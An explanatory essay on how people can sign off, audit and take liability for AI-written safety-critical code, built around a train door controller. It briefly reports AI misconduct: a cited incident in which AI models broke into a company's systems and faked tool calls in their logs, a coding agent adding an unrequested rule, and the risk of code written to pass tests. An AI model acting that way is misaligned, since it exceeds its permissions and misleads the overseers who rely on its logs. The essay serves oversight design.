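The easiest thing to measure is how long the reviewer took to approve the code after receiving it. The door controller's assessor has 6,000 rewritten lines to check, which take 20 hours at 300 lines an hour. If she approves them after two hours, she either read 3,000 lines an hour or didn't read them all. She may have a good explanation, such as a comparison tool that showed 5,400 of the lines had only moved to another file, leaving her 600 to read. She should be able to name the tool and show its output.

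A short review time is much stronger evidence that a review was not real than a long one is that it was. A file can stay open all week while the reviewer does something else, and if a company rewards slow approvals, reviewers will take longer to approve without necessarily reading more carefully.

Another trace is how often she says no. A reviewer who has approved 50 changes in a row might be careless, or the changes might have been good. Which is more likely depends on how many changes deserved rejection. Write *q* for that share. The chance that 50 changes in a row were all good is

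(1 − *q*)⁵⁰

If one change in ten is bad, this probability is about 0.5%, and her perfect record is very suspicious. If one in a hundred is bad, the probability is about 61%, and her record means almost nothing. The company usually doesn't know *q*, the share of changes that are bad, and this share shifts whenever the supplier replaces the model.

An assessor who signs four reports a year would need more than a decade to make 50 decisions. It makes more sense to count her questions, the extra tests she requested and the changes the company made as a result. These are harder to fake than a rejection, though she can still pad the list with trivial requests or have a model write them.

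The most direct method is to plant faults on purpose and count how many she finds. The score has to include false alarms, because, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out, a good reviewer also leaves correct work alone. Imagine a test with 10 faulty functions and 90 sound ones. A reviewer who flags all 100 finds every fault and has told the company nothing. One who flags 8 of the faulty functions and 9 of the sound ones is far more useful. Subtracting the rate of false alarms from the rate of detection brings this out:

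- Flags everything: 100% − 100% = 0
- Flags nothing: 0% − 0% = 0
- Flags 8 faulty and 9 sound functions: 80% − 10% = 70 percentage points

Ten faults are too few for a firm judgement. A reviewer who finds only half of such faults in the long run would still find at least eight out of ten in about one test in twenty. Repeating the test several times a year would help, but it would take time she could spend on real faults.

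The choice of faults matters even more than the number. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports an experiment with AI reviewers on short functions, each with one planted bug. Some were bugs that only someone who knew the field would recognize. For example, one function marked an aircraft as due for maintenance only when it had reached its limits for both flying hours and flights, although reaching either limit should have been enough. The AI reviewers found from 0% to 100% of such bugs, depending on how much they had to know about the field. People may show a different pattern, but a company could still make almost any reviewer look good or bad by choosing which bugs to plant.

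For the train door, the planted faults should be in places that the proof doesn't cover, such as how the controller reacts to a frozen sensor, a reading in the wrong unit or a restart between stations. It would be pointless to plant a fault that the proof checker would catch anyway. Someone who knows past door failures should choose the faults. The company should plant them in a separate copy and compare the final version with the original line by line, so that none of them ends up on a train.

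The assessor will also behave differently if she knows about the test. If the company announces it, she will hunt for faults that week, and the result will show what she can do when she tries. An unannounced test shows what she normally does, but she may reasonably resent it, and she will suspect every oddity she finds from then on. She could agree in advance to a few unannounced tests a year.

Planted faults also give a rough estimate of how many real ones are left. If an assessor finds 8 of the 10 planted faults and 4 real ones, the simplest guess is 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 real faults in total, so one remains. This assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, but the dangerous ones are often harder. A colleague who plants a fault usually makes something look slightly wrong. The rule that keeps an old speed reading for five seconds looks like sensible engineering, so an assessor could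 find every planted fault in the controller and still miss it.

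## Wording the sign-off and keeping the record

An assessor signing off a metro door controller can write what she checked, which parts she took on other people's word, and what nobody checked. The metro operator can use this statement to decide whether to run the trains, and an investigator can later work out which part of the statement was wrong. The assessor can't honestly write that the controller has no faults left, even if she found every planted fault.

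### Signing before, during and after the coding

If the only signature comes at the very end, the code is already written and the company has promised a delivery date, so any objection is hard to accommodate. Signing every change isn't workable either. If an agent makes 60 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to judge, the signer needs ten hours a day.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, propose involving people at three stages instead:

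1. Before any code exists, a person approves a *verification contract*. For each requirement, it lists guarantees specific enough for someone to prove false, and the evidence that must support each one.
2. During the coding, a separate verifier, usually another AI session, looks for broken guarantees. It sends the AI that builds the program a *counterexample*: the input, what the program did, and the guarantee it broke. The builder never sees the test itself, so it can't write code just to pass it.
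3. At release, an *assurance report* marks each requirement as verified, partially verified, violated or not verified, and a person decides whether to release the program.

The contract for the train door might guarantee that the release stays off whenever a speed sensor has no valid reading. It could require a machine-checked proof and a test in which someone unplugs the sensor as evidence. It would also list open questions, such as how old a reading may be before it stops being valid. An engineer who had to answer that question before coding began would have ruled out the five-second rule.

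The contract grows with the number of requirements rather than the length of the code, so a person can still read it when the program is far too long to read. The assurance report has no overall score, because there is no tested way to combine a proof, a few hundred tests and a list of gaps into one number.

### An experiment with 46 planted faults

Sion and April tested part of this proposal on three small web services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. Each service had a specification with ten requirements. Sion and April wrote the first specification themselves and had two AI models write the others. A third model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then built each service five times, which gave 15 programs, and wrote its own tests for each program.

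All 15 programs were correct, so Sion and April compared the tests using 46 variants of the services, each with one planted fault. They also counted how often each set of tests would have blocked one of the correct programs.

| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults found | Correct programs blocked, out of 15 | Blocked after repair of the test runner | Blocked by valid tests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
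| The builder itself | 85.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A fresh session of the same model, from the specification alone | 90.6% | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| A fresh session that also saw the code | 93.7% | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| A fresh session that saw first the specification, then the code | 95.4% | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5, from another company, in the same two steps | 85.1% | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The fresh two-step session did better than the builder on 11 faults and worse on one, and they tied on the other 34. The builder had usually got a subtle point right but hadn't tested it. For example, a payment request carries a label so that a customer who sends it twice pays only once. The label should belong to the customer, not to one login session. The builder's code handled this correctly every time, but its tests would still have passed if a later change had broken it.

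Automating the release decision is risky because tests can block correct programs. The software that ran the tests had a bug that made one common kind of test fail on every program, including correct ones. The bug accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid. In one run the builder pointed out the mistake and left its code unchanged. Even after the bug was fixed, the most thorough set of tests blocked 8 of 15 correct programs, partly because some tests required behaviour that the specification left open. A signer who sees only "block" can't tell whether the program is dangerous or the test is broken. She needs to see which test failed, and whether the builder disputes it and why.

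The GPT-5.5 result is some evidence against the advice to use a reviewer from another supplier. But Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may just have been weaker at this task. The builder also never misread the specification, so the experiment couldn't show whether a different model would catch a misreading that two copies of the same model share.

The experiment supports independent testing more than it supports the contract or the report, since the verifiers worked directly from the specification and nobody wrote either document. It also can't show how many faulty programs the process would let through, because the builder produced none.

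Reading the specification before the code helped expose gaps in the specification. Verifiers that did this raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. But none asked whether an administrator may read everyone's documents, which is Sion and April's own example of an open question. A signer should assume that any list of open questions they receive is incomplete.

### Dividing the statement

No single person is likely to know the sensors, the software and the locks well enough to vouch for all three. The obvious solution is for each specialist to sign for one part, as two DERs may already do on a single FAA form. For the repaired door controller, write *F* for "either speed sensor reads above zero or has no valid reading". As before, *v* is the train's true speed. Three people could then sign these statements:

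- Sensor engineer: *v* > 0 ⇒ *F*
- Software engineer: *F* ⇒ the release is off
- Lock engineer: the release is off ⇒ the doors stay closed

Together the statements give the operator the assurance it wants, that the doors stay closed while the train is moving. Each signer can defend her own statement before a licensing board, and if the doors do open, investigators know whom to question about what. This is much more honest than having a software engineer sign for the behaviour of a radar she has never seen.

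Even when engineers sign in good faith for separate parts of a system, there can be a fault that no signature covers. Suppose the sensor engineer considers a reading valid for 50 milliseconds, while the code accepts it for five seconds. If a sensor stops sending readings just before the train leaves a platform, its last reading is zero, and the code can use that reading to release the doors once the train is moving. The sensor engineer's statement is still true because, by his definition, there is no valid reading. The software engineer's statement is also true in the sense she intended, because her code treats the old zero as valid.

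Dividing responsibility may also weaken it, because each signer can assume that the others are being careful. In Liu and Wu's experiment, the physicians who shared responsibility with the AI's developers made the fewest correct diagnoses, though that could have been chance. An operator with three partial signatures might also have nobody to ask whether the train is fit to run.

It is probably best to keep the separate signatures and add one for the whole. The chief engineer would sign that the parts fit together. She would check that the signers use each term in the same sense, and that every assumption in one statement is either a conclusion in another or on a list of accepted risks. This takes days rather than months, because she compares a few pages of statements without redoing the work behind them. She should answer for a mismatch such as the two meanings of "valid", while the sensor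 engineer answers for the sensors. If she had to answer for everything, she would again be in the position Elish calls a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she had little control over.

### Naming what nobody checked

Some gaps will remain at release, and the signers should list them. In their example of an assurance report, Sion and April list as unverified what happens if a customer retries a payment while several copies of the service are running. They leave it to a person, not the builder, to accept such a risk.

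Accepting a gap takes different knowledge from approving the contract. Someone approving the door contract has to know what passengers need. If nobody has tested the controller in extreme cold, the person who accepts that gap has to know how cold the depot gets and be able to keep the trains there. That person could well be the head of operations rather than an engineer.

A signer can abuse such qualifications. "The doors are safe, provided that the specification, the sensors, the compiler and the hardware are correct" is true of almost any controller, including a bad one. A qualification is legitimate if it is narrow enough to act on and a named person has agreed to deal with it. The cold-weather limit passes this test, but "provided that the sensors are correct" passes only if it cites the sensor engineer's signature.

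Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, used AI to look for faults in the kernel's file-sharing code. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), he sent in fixes but bluntly warned reviewers not to trust them until they had checked everything themselves.

### What the log must hold

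Nobody can question an AI agent after its session ends, so the company has to save a record of the session. NCEES already wants engineers who use AI to keep records. *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman's proposal, describes what to save in much more detail.

The record has two layers. A session log records one run of an agent in order, including the prompts, the model's written reasoning, its replies, and every tool it used, with the results. A signed statement links one or more logs to a finished piece of work. The statement contains a *digest* of each, which is a short string computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, its digest changes.

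An investigator who examined the door controller ten years from now would have questions that this format answers only in part:

| Question | Entry that would answer it | Status in the proposed format |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the code that people signed for? | Digest of the code | Mandatory |
| What did the agent do, and when? | Session logs | At least one for code development |
| Which model wrote the code? | Model name and exact version | Optional |
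| Which specification and rules did the model see? | Copies of or links to those documents | Optional |
| Who answers for the work? | A named owner | Mandatory |
| Who reviewed it? | Named reviewers | Optional |
| What did nobody check? | A list of gaps | No field of its own |

A safety project should make all seven mandatory and check that the owner and reviewer are different people. In Kainan and Hershman's worked example, which concerns a limit on web orders, ada@myorg.com is both the owner and the only reviewer, and the whole process takes less than 20 minutes. That may be good enough for web orders, but on a railway, having the same person do both would break the rules on independent roles.

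Nobody will read the complete log of an agent's six weeks of work, but people will search it. Someone who wanted to know where the five-second rule came from could find when the model wrote it, check whether any person had asked for it, and see whether anybody opened that file afterwards. If the log showed that the model had added the rule overnight and that no prompt had mentioned old readings, they would know that no person had decided on the rule. The model's written reasoning might suggest why it added the rule, but wouldn't prove it.

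A log can also mislead, even if it is digitally signed. The signature can't show that the log was complete or prevent someone from deleting it. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reviewers found faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The logs should therefore be stored where the agent can't reach them, and the test rig's records should be kept separately, so that an investigator can compare the two.

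Kainan and Hershman propose that the delivery system reject any change whose record is missing or fails verification. They describe the components but don't report using them, so it is unclear how often the system would reject good work because its record was lost.

### What a Linux sign-off certifies

The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* document allows only humans to add the "Signed-off-by" line to a change. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code in it, make sure the code complies with the licence, and take full responsibility for it.

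The line itself certifies much less than this. It refers to the Developer Certificate of Origin, which the Linux kernel's *Submitting patches* sets out. By adding the line, a contributor certifies that she wrote the change and has the right to submit it under the open-source licence, that she based it on earlier work whose licence allows this, or that she received it from someone who certified the same. This mainly protects the project against claims that someone else owns the code, and does not certify that the code works or is safe.

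AI makes even this narrow promise harder to give. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, describes the fear that somebody could claim copyright in AI-generated code, and notes that courts may take years to settle the question. Maintainers, the developers who decide which changes go in, have to accept or reject such code before then.

A separate document, the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, says contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit. Maintainers may ask a contributor to explain the code in more detail, demand extra tests or reject the change outright. Reviewers record their judgement of the code in a "Reviewed-by" line, separate from the line that certifies the right to submit it. A supplier that builds its door controller on Linux can't use either line as evidence about train doors.

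For a few months, starting with version 7.0, kernel contributors were also supposed to record AI help by adding an "Assisted-by" line with the model's name and version. In July 2026, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming the model gave its maker free advertising and was of little use to reviewers. Corbet also noted that at least one maintainer was deleting the lines before accepting changes.

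Leading maintainers agreed to drop the requirement at a meeting in Prague on 8 October, and the current rules no longer contain it. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), about 10% of changes in the latest development cycle (1,884 of 18,533) carried the line. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, others kept quiet because they feared a backlash, and few maintainers asked about AI.

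Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, wanted some replacement. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, sarcastically told him to give up compilers and write his submissions in assembler, the low-level notation that compilers replaced. His point was that he expects contributors to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. The guidelines still ask contributors to describe their tools, and often their prompts, in the text accompanying a change. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that developers now also run several AI models on each change, which helps human reviewers.

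Torvalds's position works reasonably well for the kernel, where a maintainer can question the contributor and thousands of people may run the code before it reaches anything important. It is weaker for the train door, because the assessor has to plan her checks and would plan different ones for code written by AI. But the kernel's experience suggests she shouldn't rely on developers to declare their use of AI. A metro operator can instead require automatic logs in the contract and refuse a delivery without them, which a kernel maintainer can't do with a volunteer.

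### When a part has no competent signer

Sometimes nobody at the company can sign for one of the parts. Suppose the proof depends on a formal description of how C programs behave, and no one on the project can judge whether that description fits the compiler they use. Even if the deadline is near, the chief engineer's only honest choices are to hire a specialist, have the team redesign the controller so that it no longer needs that part of the proof, pass the question to an authority that can judge it, or refuse to sign.

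Companies may be tempted to have someone more senior sign off on AI-assisted work. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require senior approval of AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied having such a rule, but the idea is worth considering even if the report was wrong, because other companies could easily adopt it. NetBSD, another free operating system, has a public rule that its core developers must give written approval before any code from a language model goes in, according to It's FOSS.

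The kernel's rule puts the burden on the person who submits the code, who at least knows what she asked the model to do. A rule of senior approval adds a second person, who probably has more experience and finds it easier to say no. But the approver may never have worked on that part of the program, and may have 40 other requests waiting. Seniority helps if a junior engineer is afraid to object, but not if nobody understands the compiler. A company that adopts such a rule should therefore choose approvers by what they know, and let them pass a change to someone else without having to justify it to the project manager.

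### A bad statement and a better one

Suppose the company has repaired the door controller and wants a signature for its software. This statement would be easy to get:

> The door control software is safe. Formal proof and AI review have fully verified it, and to the best of our knowledge it meets all requirements.
>
> *The Door Engineering Team*

This one takes more work. The people and figures are invented:

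> I, Maria Keller, software engineer, sign for version 4.2 of the door control software, digest 9f3c71.
>
> It keeps the door release off whenever either speed sensor reads above zero or has sent no reading for 50 milliseconds. It switches the release on when the driver presses the button and both sensors have just read zero.
>
> An AI model wrote the code, and a proof that it meets issue 7 of the specification. Two separate proof checkers accepted the proof. I read the 600 lines that can affect the release. Tom Adeyemi confirmed with an analysis tool that no other lines can, and ran 240 tests on the train's own processor. He wrote those tests without AI. I haven't read the other 19,400 lines or the proof.
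>
> I rely on Priya Nair for the sensors and Jonas Weber for the locks, and attach their signed statements.
>
> Nobody has tested the controller below −25 °C. Ana Ruiz, head of operations, has accepted this limit and will keep the trains in the depot on colder days.
>
> This statement lapses if anyone changes the software, the specification, the compiler or the processor. Record D-118 holds the session logs, tool versions and test results.
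>
> *Maria Keller*

Keller signs in her own name because a licensing board can question her but not a team. She also gives the version and digest so that nobody can later attach her signature to different code.

"Safe" is too broad a word for a software engineer to sign off on. It covers the locks, the sensors and the driver's training, and people could argue for years about whether it was true. Keller makes a claim about behaviour that a tester with a stopwatch could disprove in an afternoon. She also writes "50 milliseconds" instead of "valid", because Nair might interpret "valid" differently than she does.

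"Fully verified" leaves out the specification. The proof checkers accepted a proof about issue 7 of the specification, and if issue 7 has a mistake, a reader of the second statement knows which document to open. The first statement also presents the AI review as equal to the proof. Keller doesn't mention an AI review, because a model's failure to find faults is weak evidence that there are none.

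The phrase "to the best of our knowledge" protects signers most when they know least, though it sounds modest. A team that had read nothing could sign it truthfully. Keller instead states what she read and what she didn't. Admitting that she left 19,400 lines unread may make her look less thorough than the team, but the safety assessor can then see where to spend her time. The assessor also has a reason to check Adeyemi's analysis, because Keller relied on it when she decided to skip those lines.

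The person responsible for the cold-weather limit can enforce it. If Keller had written only that the controller was "untested at extreme temperatures", the operator might have filed the statement and run the trains in January anyway.

The last difference would show up after release. If the company has the model fix a spelling mistake on the driver's display and the model also rewrites 6,000 lines, the team's statement still seems to cover the new program, but Keller's has lapsed and someone has to ask her to sign again.

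## Working out who is liable when signed work fails

An investigator could use Maria Keller's statement to find out who vouched for which part of the door controller. The statement wouldn't settle who has to pay if somebody gets hurt, because courts decide that under general liability rules, few of which mention signatures.

Suppose the company had never noticed the danger in the five-second rule. Keller read the 600 lines that can affect the door release, took the rule for a sensible way to handle short sensor dropouts, and signed. Nobody tested the controller with a speed sensor unplugged. The assessor's firm gave a positive report, and the metro operator put the controller into service in January 2027. In March, a speed sensor stopped sending readings while a train was at a platform. The train pulled away, the driver pressed the door button by mistake three seconds later, and the doors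 opened at about 11 km/h. A passenger fell onto the track, and his losses came to €2 million.

He will probably sue the operator first, because it was carrying him. He can also bring claims against the people and companies behind the controller, and so can the operator, to recover what it pays him. The door company appears twice in the table because it is both Keller's employer and the manufacturer.

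| Defendant | What the passenger has to show | What the signature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Keller, the signer | She owed him a duty of care, was careless, and so caused foreseeable harm | It proves that she took on the job of checking |
| The door company, as employer | Keller or another employee was careless at work | It points to an employee whose carelessness the company must pay for |
| The door company, as manufacturer | The controller was defective and injured him | Almost nothing |
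| The assessor's firm | The same as for Keller, measured against a careful assessor | It proves that the firm expected others to rely on its judgement |
| The AI supplier | The supplier was careless, or its model was itself a defective product | It helps the supplier, who can say that a professional was supposed to catch the fault |

### Whether the signer was careless

The passenger's claim against Keller is for negligence. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* lists what the passenger must prove in England: a duty of care, a failure to meet the required standard, a loss caused by that failure, and sufficient foreseeability of that loss.

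On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a group of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on AI harms, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement is a useful guide to negligence involving AI, though it doesn't bind any court. The UKJT thinks existing English law can handle most AI disputes, and that using AI may make little difference to whether a professional owes somebody a duty. Its example is a radiologist, who owes the patient the same duty whether she reads a scan with AI or with the naked eye.

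The harder question is usually how careful the professional had to be. English courts apply the *Bolam* test, named after a 1957 hospital case, under which a professional isn't negligent if a responsible body of members of the same profession would have acted as she did. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that the test still applies when clinicians use AI. The test is awkward for Keller because no body of engineers has a settled way of checking AI-written door controllers. The taskforce would have courts look at guidance from professional bodies and expert evidence of what competent practitioners do. Advice from a licensing board could therefore count against her in court even if it isn't legally binding.

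In this accident, the experts might not need to discuss AI much. Competent door engineers ask what happens when a sensor fails, and they can test that in minutes by unplugging one. Keller would probably lose on that point whoever had written the code. If the fault had been a rare interaction that neither a careful reading nor the usual tests would expose, she would probably win, and the passenger would have to seek his €2 million from someone else.

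Relying on AI can be careless in other ways. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes several of the UKJT's examples, such as using a new or untested system for client work without investigating it first. A professional should make sure someone has tested the system for the task, and be able to explain broadly how it works. The UKJT expects courts to find professionals negligent if they don't oversee what the AI produces.

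American engineers get similar advice. The ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of the US engineering firms' association, interviewed 21 people for *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), including insurers, lawyers and licensing officials. The legal and insurance professionals said that an AI error becomes a liability when an engineer relies on it without proper review. The institute chose its interviewees for their experience, so their agreement doesn't show what most engineers or courts think.

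### Whether skipping an AI check is careless

Keller could also have asked a fresh session of the model to list every behaviour the specification leaves open. She didn't, and the passenger's lawyer might call that careless too.

The UKJT accepts this kind of argument in principle. A professional can be liable for not using AI if a reasonable professional of comparable rank and specialism would have used it. Its example is a solicitor who never suggests an AI tool to a client with a huge volume of documents to review. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists architects among the professionals who owe this duty of skill and care, so engineers probably owe it too. The ACEC Research Institute also expects people will one day ask engineers why they did or didn't use a particular AI review.

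For now, such a claim against a door engineer would be difficult to prove, because the passenger would need experts to testify that careful engineers already run this check. The claim becomes easier to prove as more engineers adopt the check.

Ordinarily, he must also prove that the check would more likely than not have made a difference. If an AI review finds faults like the five-second rule 40% of the time, skipping it probably didn't cause the accident, and he gets nothing on this point. If it finds them 60% of the time, he can recover his whole loss. Unplugging the sensor would have exposed the rule almost every time, so he should build his case on the missing test. Courts sometimes accept a looser standard, requiring only that carelessness materially contributed to the harm. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the UKJT expanded its discussion of that standard in the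 final statement.

### The employer and the assessor's firm

If Keller was careless in the course of her job, the door company has to pay for the damage, even if its managers did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. But as Mishcon de Reya explains, a company isn't vicariously liable for an AI tool, which is neither an employee nor a legal person.

If a model makes a mistake and nobody signs, a passenger suing for negligence has to find earlier human carelessness, perhaps in how the company chose the model or planned the checks. If Keller signed the work, the passenger doesn't have to look that far back. The company itself can also be negligent, for instance if it gave her two days for work that needed six weeks.

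The assessor's firm has a contract with the operator but not with the passenger, who may still be able to sue it. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built light aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger hurt when it crashed. An assessor who signs a report on train doors is in a similar position, though a court might distinguish certifying that a machine is fit for use from giving an opinion on whether its developers have shown that it is safe.

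Keller's firm may have capped its liability in its contract, and A&O Shearman describes such clauses throughout the supply chain. A cap can limit what the operator recovers, but it doesn't bind a passenger who never agreed to it. English law also doesn't let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The careful wording of Keller's statement doesn't bind the passenger either. She told the operator and the assessor which lines she hadn't read, but the passenger never saw the statement.

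### The manufacturer pays without fault

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. It makes clear that software counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. A door controller that opens the doors of a moving train is plainly defective.

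The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction changed the date from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The directive covers the controller that went into service in January, but an identical one that entered service in November would fall under the older rules.

Three of its provisions matter for code that nobody fully understands:

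- **Late discoveries.** In most countries a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time wasn't advanced enough to reveal the defect. The door company can't use this defence. It concerns what anyone could have discovered, so it makes no difference that Keller had misunderstood the rule or that a model had written it.
- **Complexity.** If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for an injured person to prove a defect or its role in the accident, a court may presume it. A passenger facing 20,000 lines of code that the company's own staff can't explain has a good argument for this. By keeping code that nobody understands, the company makes its own defence harder.
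- **Disclosure.** Courts must be able to order companies to present evidence in an accessible and understandable form. The door company might have to turn six weeks of session logs into something a judge can follow.

The company also stays responsible for later updates as long as it can still supply them. If it fixes a spelling mistake and the model breaks the door logic in the same update, the company is liable for the new fault. If it built free software written by volunteers into the controller, it would also be liable for a defect in that software, but the volunteers would not. The operator can't use the directive to claim for its damaged train, because the directive doesn't cover property used only for business.

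Keller and the assessor's firm don't face this kind of claim. She is an employee, not a manufacturer, and the directive doesn't apply to services as such. But it leaves national negligence law in place, so the passenger can still sue them for negligence.

The rules depend partly on where the accident happens. With less than four months left before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished writing the directive into national law (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, and five with no known public progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, and published it on 27 October. On 4 December, Austria still had only a ministry's draft. In a country that misses the deadline, a passenger generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company and has to use the old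 national law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

Finland is denying manufacturers the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany keeps it. Britain is outside the EU and has its own strict liability law. According to Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, that law covers AI only when it is part of a physical product, and the door controller is a physical product.

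In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Many states require a person who blames a product's design to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. That makes the test more like negligence, but the passenger could meet it easily, because the company could have kept the release off whenever the sensor sent no signal.

### Why the AI supplier may escape

The supplier of the model that wrote the five-second rule is more likely than the door company to pay nothing. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the UKJT's view that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for downstream harm that they couldn't foresee. But Pinsent Masons reports that the UKJT also thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

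A coding agent fits both descriptions. It worked overnight with nobody watching, but its code couldn't reach a train until Keller, the assessor and the operator had each approved it. The supplier will point to their signatures. A signature can thus protect the technology company by shifting blame to the signer, a pattern Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

The directive doesn't clearly help the passenger here either. It treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, but it classes "the mere source code of software" as information, not as a product. The model produced source code, which the door company compiled, checked and installed itself. The passenger would have to argue that the coding model was the defective product and that its defect injured him through those steps. Nobody seems to have tested this argument in court.

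The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about whether to revive them. Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, while the centre-right thought the existing AI Act was enough.

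### How a machine's opinion changes the blame

If the passenger sues Keller in the United States, a jury will probably decide whether she acted reasonably. In Germany, a court would usually appoint an independent expert and give the expert's opinion a lot of weight. Researchers have tested how both jurors and experts make this kind of judgment, but only with medical cases.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults a case in which a patient was harmed after a physician accepted or rejected an AI system's advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The patient had ovarian cancer, and the physician gave her either the standard dose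 of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful physicians could have made the same decision.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
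| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The treatment and the harm are the same within each pair of rows, and respondents always rated the physician as more reasonable when the AI agreed. Among US adults the difference is 0.42 points for both doses. Some of the German differences could be due to chance, but the largest difference in the table, 0.76 points, comes from German physicians judging the nonstandard dose, so expertise evidently didn't make people ignore the AI's advice.

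Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a similar result from an experiment in which laypeople acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. They judged the radiologist more harshly if an AI system had found the bleed. Just over 56% sided with the patient when they read nothing about AI, and 50% did when the AI had missed the bleed too. When the AI had found it, jurors were less harsh if they were told its error rates, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

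A follow-up with 282 mock jurors tested whether the way the radiologist worked affected blame. In each version, the AI flagged the scan as abnormal and the radiologist still missed the bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of the jurors blamed the radiologist when he or she had looked at the scan once, but only 53% did when the radiologist had looked twice. The outcome for the patient was the same, but the second look evidently made the radiologist seem more careful.

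These results apply only partly to engineers. The AI in the medical studies gave a second opinion on a person's decision, whereas the model in Keller's case wrote the work she was reviewing. A juror might excuse her for trusting a model that is usually right, or might think that checking it was her whole job. Participants also read a short invented case alone, without hearing from lawyers or rival experts or deliberating with other jurors. The experiments measured blame or reasonableness, so they don't show how a court would divide €2 million between an engineer, her employer and an AI supplier.

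The closest match is a case in which an AI reviewer warns Keller about the five-second rule and she dismisses the warning. A jury would probably be hard on her. This gives engineers a bad reason not to run such a reviewer, since a warning they never received can't appear in the logs. But AI reviewers raise many false alarms, so even a careful signer has to dismiss most warnings. If Keller records that 195 of the tool's 200 warnings turned out to be false, and why she rejected each one, a jury can weigh her mistake against the many warnings she was right to dismiss.

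### What insurers will cover

Few engineers have €2 million, so an insurer often pays. The door company needs product liability cover for injuries caused by its controllers and professional liability cover for careless engineering.

Some insurers have begun to exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, which drafts standard forms for many American insurers, offered them optional clauses from January 2026 that exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. One of these clauses is written for products and completed work. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion in 2025 for professional and management liability, covering any actual or alleged use of AI. Depending on its wording, such a clause could remove the cover for this accident even though the controller contains no AI.

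A clause may exist without being in the door company's policy, so somebody has to read the policy. The ACEC Research Institute advises firms to reassess their insurance as they use more AI, and Clyde & Co advises insurers to consider how explicitly their policies address it. A notice to German insurance brokers, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), warns that the new product liability law may leave businesses with gaps in their cover. The warning is reasonable, even though brokers make money by selling insurance, because many companies bought their policies before software clearly counted as a product.

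Professional liability policies usually cover claims made while the policy is running, whenever the work was done. Keller may sign in 2026 under a policy that doesn't mention AI, and face a claim in 2031 under a renewal that excludes it. The controller may run for thirty years, so a claim could come long after she signs. Before signing, she should ask whether the policy covers AI-written code, whether it covers her personally, and what happens to her cover if she changes jobs or the company closes.

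### Should the firm or the person pay?

Many people would put all the liability on firms, which can spread the cost over their customers. The door company also chose the model, set the deadline and decided who could see what.

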